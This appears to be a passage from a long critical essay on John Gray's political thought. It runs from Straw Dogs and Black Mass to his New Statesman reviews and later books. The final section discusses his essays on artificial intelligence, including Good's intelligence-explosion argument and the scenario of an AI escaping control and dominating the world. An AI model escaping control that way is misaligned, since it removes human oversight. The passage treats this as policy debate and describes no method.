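Eagleton also said that Gray was attacking a straw man, the starry-eyed rationalist who died out with John Stuart Mill. Taylor, a humanist himself, made the same complaint when he interviewed Gray for New Humanist. He said he knew many liberal humanists and could hardly think of one who believed in a grand story of progress. Gray replied that some humanists hold their beliefs without much depth and that others are too rigid to examine them. Taylor later complained in *Liberal portions of blame* (2007) that this leaves no room for a humanist who has looked for utopian beliefs in himself and found none.

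Gray gave a better answer in the same interview. He guessed that Taylor thought nothing in human nature prevented improvements from accumulating until, for instance, the world had no poverty left. Many people do believe this, and in 2005 a large British campaign called itself Make Poverty History. But Gray was wrong to suppose that everyone who works for reform must believe it.

Postel objected mainly to the politics. In *Straw Dogs* Gray blamed the destruction of nature on the success of "an exceptionally rapacious primate" rather than on capitalism or any human institution. If that is so, Postel asked, why bother with alternative energy or an international climate agreement? He called the book a programme for complete political passivity. He also could not reconcile it with its short sequel, *Al Qaeda and What It Means to Be Modern* (2003), in which Gray wanted people to rethink how different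 regimes could coexist in peace. Postel saw little reason for a writer who looked forward to a time when humans had ceased to matter to care about this.

The charge is fair against *Straw Dogs*, whose readers could reasonably conclude that nothing they did would make much difference, but not against Gray's politics as a whole. Derbyshire quotes his description of politics as the "art of devising temporary remedies for recurring evils", which leaves people plenty to do.

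The journalist Francis Wheen mocked Gray's changes of mind. The jacket of *Enlightenment's Wake* had advertised the elements of Gray's "new position", and in *How Mumbo-Jumbo Conquered the World* (2004) Wheen suggested printing the same line on everything Gray wrote. Bull instead admired Gray for revising his views in the light of new evidence. Gray's changes of mind are a reason to discount the certainty of his tone, since he had sounded nearly as sure of several positions he later gave up, but they do not make him wrong about progress.

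### The return of torture

Torture was Gray's favourite example of how gains can be lost. In *A Modest Proposal* (Gray, 2003), a New Statesman satire in the manner of Jonathan Swift, he pretended to welcome its return as the next step in human progress. The satire started from a real proposal by Alan Dershowitz, a Harvard law professor known for defending civil liberties, that American courts issue "torture warrants" so that a practice which went on anyway would at least come under the law.

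Gray's narrator uses Rawls to extend the idea. If basic liberties, properly defined, can never conflict, then nobody can have a right to attack them. The narrator concludes that torturing a terrorist by due process violates no rights, and that terrorists even have a right to be tortured. The narrator adds that interrogators will need counselling, and that states refusing to modernise their laws will face regime change. Some readers took the satire seriously, and Gray was still receiving protests years later, as Malik (2013) reports in *From the Vaults*, in a review he first published in 2009.

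In spring 2004 photographs appeared of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Gray told New Humanist that liberal humanists had been incredulous when he said torture would come back. He deserves credit for taking the danger seriously, but his claim was less of a prediction than he implied, because his own essay treats torture as something Americans already used, often by sending suspects to friendly dictatorships.

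Taylor and Malik both replied that the widespread condemnation of the abuse was itself a sign of moral progress. Malik added that nobody would have abolished torture or slavery without believing that people could change the world. This is a good argument against fatalism, but it doesn't answer Gray's narrower point, because reformers can believe in a change without believing that it is permanent. The condemnation also didn't protect the prisoners. Barack Obama banned the harsh methods in January 2009, soon after he became president. Gray could count the ban as part of the same cycle of gain and loss, but it also suggests that a well-established moral standard makes a loss easier to reverse.

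### Black Mass

In *Black Mass: Apocalyptic Religion and the Death of Utopia* (2007), Gray used the idea of disguised religion to explain political violence. He started from the first Christians, who expected God to destroy evil in a final battle and end sickness, hunger, war and oppression. Later theologians reinterpreted this End-Time as a spiritual change, but medieval mass movements went on expecting it to happen. The French Jacobins and the Russian Bolsheviks detested Christianity but still believed in a sudden break in history that would end the old evils, and they expected human beings, rather than God, to bring it about. Gray thought this made terror likely, because people who pursue an impossible aim have to use force against those who will not conform. He placed Nazism in the same tradition.

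Gray then added the American neoconservatives, who wanted the United States to spread democracy, by force if necessary. In his view, they shared the communists' faith that the world was converging on one system, and expected democracy to emerge in Iraq, where it had never existed, once an army had removed the dictator. The Hedgehog Review's *John Gray's Black Mass* (2008) notes that he took his definition of utopia, "the pursuit of a condition of harmony", from Berlin. Ryan's *The Danger of Utopia* summarises Gray's alternative as realism in politics, together with some room in public life for the needs that religion satisfies.

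Even unfriendly reviewers liked what he wrote about Iraq. Taylor found the critique of the war on terror "utterly persuasive", and the Mises Institute's reviewer, who rejected Gray's attacks on free markets, thought the war a much worthier target. The philosopher A. C. Grayling (2007), however, called the book a padded-out essay on Iraq and said that nobody needed an upside-down history of the West to see why the war was failing. He has a point, because the invaders broke up the Iraqi state with little idea of what would replace it, and that explains most of the disaster without reference to medieval prophecy. Gray's history might still explain why intelligent people expected the plan to work. To show this, he would have to find Christian ideas in their reasoning, but Bull observed that he treats a slogan such as "axis of evil" as though it were real theology.

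Grayling also accused Gray of calling every outlook a religion, which made the word meaningless. For Grayling, a religion requires belief in supernatural beings, so neither liberalism nor Stalinism is one. Gray can reply that an expectation about history may outlive belief in God. This is plausible for the Bolsheviks, who did think that history had a goal, but much less so for people who want better dentistry or fairer courts. Yet Gray included gradual reformers too, because he thought all theories of progress were myths that answer a need for meaning. Grayling responded that "meliorism is not perfectibilism", since people can try to make things better without believing in a golden age. His objection succeeds against Gray's treatment of gradual reformers in *Black Mass*.

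Will Hutton, a British writer on economics who had known Gray for years, thought Gray's whole method was at fault. He told Derbyshire that Gray traced every mistake, from Mao and Hitler to New Labour and Alan Greenspan, the former head of the American central bank, to the Enlightenment. An explanation that fits Greenspan's low interest rates as well as it fits Hitler's genocide cannot show why the two men acted so differently. Grayling, however, went too far the other way. He described Nazism and Soviet communism as simply opposed to the Enlightenment and credited its heirs with defeating both. But the Soviet army did most of the fighting against Nazi Germany, and the Bolsheviks saw themselves as successors to the French revolutionaries.

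### Gains that can be lost

Taylor complained that Gray had ignored all criticism of *Straw Dogs* when he wrote *Black Mass*. Gray did answer some academic opponents. In *Reply to Critics*, Gray (2006) accused liberals who based their politics on value pluralism of relying on an "undefended and implausible theory of history". His replies to the wider public came mostly in interviews. He accepted in New Humanist that Europe was better in 1990 than in 1940 and that some reforms had greatly improved people's lives. In October 2009 he told Times Higher Education that real gains "can and will be lost", and that belief in progress is a narcotic that stops people from taking precautions against dangers such as economic collapse or the rise of the far right. He recalled that after the Soviet Union fell, foundations stopped paying for foreign-policy programmes because they expected a world without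 conflict.

It matters a great deal whether Gray means that gains can be lost or that they all will be. The first claim is true, but Taylor and most other humanists already agree with it. The second is striking, and Gray supports it only with examples of losses. Bull pointed out that anyone who sees no overall trend in history must suppose that gains and losses roughly cancel out, although Gray denies that anybody can add them up. Some of the evidence also counts against the second claim. Slavery survives, as Gray says, but it is now mostly a hidden crime, whereas governments once protected it as a trade. By 2023 Gray was a little more cautious, telling Sullivan that gains are "nearly always" lost.

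Gray's point about precautions is stronger. People who think peace is permanent will not spend much on defending it. That is a reason for them to believe that gains can be lost, but not that every gain will be lost whatever they do, since precautions would then seem less worthwhile. Gray could reply that doctors treat patients who will eventually die, and that thirty years of peace are worth having even if a war follows. This is a decent answer to Postel, and it makes Gray a cautious reformer, fairly close to Taylor, who favoured piecemeal improvement. It does not answer Hutton, because the fragility of political gains has no bearing on whether Hitler was a product of the Enlightenment.

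### Retirement from the LSE

Gray, who turned 60 in April 2008, most probably retired that year, while these arguments were still going on. Derbyshire wrote in April 2009 that Gray had left the LSE the year before, Times Higher Education also gives 2008, and the University of Oxford's *The Strange Rise of Illiberalism* describes him as School Professor of European Thought until that year. Sullivan and LittleSis, an online database of influential people, give 2007. The school's own record of his publications, LSE Research Online's *Items where Author is "Gray, John"*, has entries up to 2007 but no retirement date. Derbyshire and Times Higher Education both interviewed Gray within two years of his retirement, so their date is safer, and a departure early in 2008 would explain why others put it in 2007.

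## Reviewer and essayist at the New Statesman, to 2026

Gray left university teaching partly because he wanted readers outside it. He told Conversations with Tyler that he also wanted to write in forms academics seldom accept, such as short sections mixing argument with stories about people. The New Statesman, a British political and literary weekly, suited both aims. *John Gray on 110 years of the New Statesman* (Jacobson, 2023) dates his work there from 1996. The blurb for the magazine's podcast *Is liberalism dead?* (2025) says "over 30 years", which suggests a slightly earlier start. In April 2009 a note beneath Derbyshire's profile described Gray as "one of our lead book reviewers". Sullivan called him the magazine's lead reviewer in 2023, and his author page there describes him as a contributing writer.

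Gray has reviewed spy novels and television drama as well as philosophy for the New Statesman. In 1999 he wrote that the failures of the old parties were creating an opening for a new kind of populist, a forecast that has held up better than most of his others. In 2023 he told Jacobson that he regretted not having criticised Tony Blair's "thoughtless constitutional reforms" and that he had missed how incoherent Blair's project was. This account fits Swain's report from 2000 better than Gray's claim in 2009 that he had turned on Blair quickly.

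Gray supported leaving the European Union in the June 2016 referendum. He had long thought that people need a state to protect them from world markets, and Derbyshire reports him saying in January 2009 that Britain, with its unusually open economy, needed this more than most. On that view, the EU's guarantee of free movement for goods, capital and workers removes some of the state's means of protection. Supporters of membership could reply that a large bloc can stand up to multinational firms better than one medium-sized country can. Britain also did not act as a protective state after it left. *Why I am not a post-liberal* (Gray, 2025) describes unprecedented immigration from Blair's time to that of Boris Johnson, the prime minister who took Britain out. Leaving gave ministers more power over immigration but did not ensure that they would use it.

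### Reviews that argue a case

Gray often uses reviews to argue for something he already believes, which can make him less fair to the book. One critic complained in an article on the New Statesman website that Gray had only pretended to review a memoir by the biologist Richard Dawkins. Gray's quarrel with Kenan Malik is better documented, because Malik cited page numbers in his reply.

In June 2014 Gray reviewed Malik's *The Quest for a Moral Compass*, a global history of ethics. He compared it to the work of W. E. H. Lecky, a Victorian historian who described reason slowly defeating custom and religion. He accused Malik of leaving out whatever was repugnant in rationalism, and wrote that readers would not learn that Kant called Jews "a nation of cheaters", or that the biologist T. H. Huxley drew up a detailed classification of races.

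In the rest of the review, Gray argued that the modern idea of morality, as a set of laws protecting something precious in every human being, comes from belief in one God. In his account, the Greeks instead saw ethics as the art of living, and Aristotle did not mean women, slaves or foreigners to practise it. Marx saw humanity as a single agent struggling towards freedom, an idea he had borrowed from Judaism and Christianity. Malik wanted to keep the universal values without the religion, and Gray thought this left them "hanging in empty space".

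Malik (2014), in *Ignorance, Dishonesty and John Gray*, published the full text of a letter that he said the magazine had cut savagely. His book had said that even staunch liberals such as Darwin and Huxley saw racial hierarchies as natural. It had also mentioned Aristotle's defence of slavery, called the moral world of the *Iliad* alien to ours, and given a chapter to Asian, African and Caribbean thinkers who asked what European ideals were worth after slavery. Malik did not answer the remarks about Kant and Voltaire, but he wins the factual dispute. A reviewer who calls an author dishonest should represent the book fairly, and on race Gray did not. Malik says the magazine cut exactly these rebuttals, so its readers saw the charge without most of the answer.

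Malik's letter does not address Gray's philosophical argument, which is weaker than it sounds. Even if belief in universal values began with monotheism, people may since have found other reasons for it. Gray had given one himself in *Two Faces of Liberalism*, where he based his universal minimum on the shared experience of suffering, which requires neither God nor a collective agent called humanity. He can rightly reply that a short list of evils is much less than the single system of values he attributed to Malik, but the list still means that some values are universal, and the two men then disagree about how many.

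His review of Colin Kidd's *Twilight of the Dons* in July 2026 is fairer to its subject. Kidd's book covers British intellectuals from the Second World War to Thatcherism, and Gray objected that it pays too much attention to the few dons who sympathised with Thatcher. He said the ideas behind Thatcherism came from think tanks, above all the Institute of Economic Affairs. He could speak from experience, having written for the institute. He also recalled the Conservative Philosophy Group, which met in a politician's London house and which Thatcher attended twice. When somebody there asked whether she was a true conservative, the philosopher Michael Oakeshott collapsed in laughter. Gray judged that the group had no influence on policy.

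Gray then turned to the present, which lies outside Kidd's period. Ministers who wanted universities to behave like businesses had no real prices to go by, so they invented measures such as the "impact" of research, and needed a class of managers to apply them. Gray quoted the historian Elie Kedourie, who compared the result to a command economy. The argument is good and, surprisingly, Hayekian. Gray also called the whole sector a house of cards and wrote that artificial intelligence was making the bureaucratic university obsolete, but did not say whether he meant its teaching, examinations or paperwork. William Whyte, who reviewed the same book for Literary Review, noted that dons adapt quickly, having once courted the BBC and now launching podcasts. He suspected that in thirty years the present might look like another golden age.

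### Later books and the return of Hobbes

Gray's books after 2008 mostly extend *Straw Dogs*. *The Immortalization Commission* (2011) is about attempts to defeat death through science, by Victorian researchers who collected messages from the dead and by Bolsheviks who hoped technology would abolish dying. In California in the 1980s, Gray had met people with the same hope, who planned to have their bodies or brains frozen until medicine could revive them. He said on Conversations with Tyler that he asked them why they expected the firm storing them, American contract law or capitalism to last another hundred years, and that they called him appallingly pessimistic. His objection is better than most because it would hold even if the biology worked, although someone with no other chance of revival might still think a poor chance worth paying for.

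Gray then published *The Silence of Animals* in 2013 and *The Soul of the Marionette*, on free will, in 2015. Standpoint's *Elegy For Gray* called the latter a repudiation of the West in favour of fatalism. *Seven Types of Atheism* (2018) distinguishes Gray's own unbelief from atheism that puts humanity in God's place, and *Feline Philosophy* (2020) presents cats as models of living well without needing a philosophy.

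*The New Leviathans* (2023) returned to politics through Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that nobody is safe without a common power to keep order, so people have reason to obey a ruler strong enough to protect them. Christianity Today explains that Gray reads this "state of nature" as something that happens when a society breaks down, not as the distant past, so it can return. Hobbes wanted the state to provide safety and the chance of a comfortable life. According to Prospect's *John Gray’s challenge to liberals* (2023), Gray thinks today's states also try to give their subjects meaning, as "engineers of souls" who struggle to control thought and language. The contrast is a little too neat, since Hobbes also let the ruler decide which doctrines people might teach, though for the sake of peace. Damage's *Pseudo-Leviathans* objected that these new states are much weaker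 than Gray claims. His later writing supports the objection, since by 2025 he was describing an "enfeebled" British state that could not control its borders or protect worshippers in a synagogue. Such a state can still police opinions, but the name Leviathan fits it poorly because it lacks the strength to protect people.

When the book came out, Gray told an audience at the UnHerd Club in London that liberal civilisation had passed into history and would not return, though he hoped that something like toleration might revive. Two years later, in *Why I am not a post-liberal*, he wrote that countries such as Britain had a future only in "renewing not rejecting liberal values". The two statements conflict less than they seem to. He still thought that the liberalism of the last two centuries had depended on Western power and would end with it, but he wanted to renew an older liberalism of individual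 liberty under a strong state, which he traced to Hobbes.

In the 2025 essay, Gray argued against the post-liberals, who blame individualism for the decay of community and want to restore a shared morality. He recalled asking one of their heroes, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, to name an existing society that individualism had not corroded. MacIntyre suggested Rajasthan, but Gray was unconvinced. He argued that most people in Britain do not want to live in close-knit communities of that kind. They want to get along with one another, which he thought required one law for everybody.

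Gray also changed his mind in the essay without pointing it out. In 2000 he had used the Ottoman Empire as one of his examples of peaceful coexistence, but in 2025 he treated it as a warning. He thought Britain was dividing into protected groups in much the same way, and that the state should constrain such groups and make sure anyone can leave them. This concedes much of Crowder's earlier argument against him. The Critic's *John Gray is wrong about postliberalism* replied that a strong state needs a strong culture behind it. This is a reasonable worry, because police and courts work badly where people feel no loyalty to the law, and Gray does not explain where that loyalty would come from.

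### Artificial intelligence

Gray's interest in people who expect science to save them led him to write about Silicon Valley. *John Gray and Peter Thiel* (Gray, 2024) is a conversation with one of the Valley's richest investors. In another article, listed by the New Statesman, he traced the Valley's delusions to the philosophy of magic. His two main essays on artificial intelligence, both book reviews, treat it as a real and probably uncontrollable change, not as a delusion.

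In *The human era is ending*, Gray (2023) discussed a new edition of James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. He began with I. J. Good, a mathematician who broke codes at Bletchley Park in the Second World War. In 1965 Good argued that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a cleverer successor, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good first thought that human survival depended on making such a machine. By 1998 he expected it to cause human extinction, because international competition would prevent anyone from holding back.

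Gray accepted Good's reasoning but only part of his conclusion. He expected many machine minds to come into conflict, like the gods in Homer, and thought they might destroy one another. He mainly feared that people would survive but lose much of what makes life human, by replacing difficult friends and lovers with undemanding artificial ones and giving up the chance events of a bodily, mortal life. He took a similar view in *The New Leviathans*, published a month later, which *Prospect* summed up as a warning to prepare for irrelevance rather than extinction.

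Gray's *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, from April 2026, is a review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Much of it repeats the earlier essay, including the warring gods. Gray gives more space to unemployment, which took up a sentence or so in 2023. He expects translators, solicitors, accountants and lecturers to lose their jobs as farm workers did after the tractor, only faster, and he expects the newly poor to turn to revolutionary politics. He is also warmer towards the people building AI. In 2023 he sided with Barrat's alarm, but here he praises Hassabis for seeing the dangers and carrying on, since there is "more dignity in being a player" than in vainly trying to leave the game. Gray also believes that technology develops with a momentum of its own, which makes it hard to see why Hassabis deserves the credit.

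The best argument in the 2026 review comes from value pluralism. Hassabis and his colleague Mustafa Suleyman said in DeepMind's business plan that society's problems had become too complex for human brains, and proposed artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, as the solution. Gray answered that people disagree about what the problems are. After the crash of 2008, some wanted to stabilise capitalism and others wanted to replace it. Assisted dying is a clearer case. A machine might find out how often ill people feel pressure to end their lives, and whether safeguards work. It could not establish how much that pressure matters compared with the freedom of a patient who wants to die, because people who agreed on every fact could still weigh the two differently. This argument defeats the idea that intelligence alone could settle politics, but it has less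 force against Hassabis's practical work. His team's AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of proteins, which biologists had been trying to do for fifty years, and hardly anyone's values conflicted with that goal.

Gray also thinks that machines may become conscious. He argues that human minds are made of matter, so matter can be aware, and he sees no reason why it has to be alive. Many sceptics reply that feeling depends on having a body with senses. Gray points to the octopus, whose body is nothing like ours and which surely has an inner life, and he predicts that machines will soon acquire feelings from the sensors of robots. If consciousness is a natural phenomenon, his argument about matter is sound, and it shows that nobody should rule out conscious machines in advance. But his prediction does not follow from it. An octopus has a nervous system that evolved to keep it alive, and a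 thermostat has a sensor but presumably feels nothing. Gray does not say what a robot would need besides sensors in order to feel.

Gray sees the main danger in rival AI systems that serve rival states. His 2023 essay gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a satellite system wrongly reported an American missile attack, who judged that it was a false alarm. If each side hands such decisions to machines for fear that the other will be quicker, nobody in Petrov's position will have time to doubt. Gray thinks that a nuclear war of this kind would kill billions of people but would probably be worse for the machines, because their data centres need electricity and fresh water. He dismisses the other common fear, that a single system will escape control and dominate the world, as a leftover from monotheism. He dismisses it too quickly, because Good's argument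 for how one machine might get far ahead of everyone, which Gray himself quoted, contains no theology.

Gray calls global bans "unenforceable". He argues that the United States or the European Union might stop some research, but China and others would continue, and "there is no 'we' that could halt the process". He approved of Hassabis's refusal to sign an open letter of March 2023 that demanded a pause. Hassabis has proposed an international body to coordinate the last steps towards general intelligence, but accepts that one or two countries or companies could ruin the plan by staying out.

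Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, American researchers who want an international treaty to stop the most advanced AI work, give a direct reply in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Training the most capable systems takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make and which run in data centres that use a great deal of power. Inspectors could therefore count the chips and monitor their use, much as they monitor nuclear material. Gray could answer that better methods will let people do the same work with fewer chips, which would be easier to hide. Yudkowsky and Soares see this difficulty and want to restrict research into such methods too, but that would severely limit scientific freedom and would also be hard to police.

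Even so, Gray has not shown that limits are impossible. He is right that humanity is not an agent, but a treaty needs only governments, and only a few matter most here. China's rivalry with the United States does not mean that China would refuse. The Soviet Union and the United States limited nuclear tests and missiles while still preparing to fight each other, because both feared the same war and could check much of what the other was doing. If rivalry between states is the main danger, as Gray says, their leaders have a similar reason to bargain over machines. The Cold War treaties left thousands of warheads in place, so he has grounds to expect that any agreement would be partial and that somebody would try to cheat.
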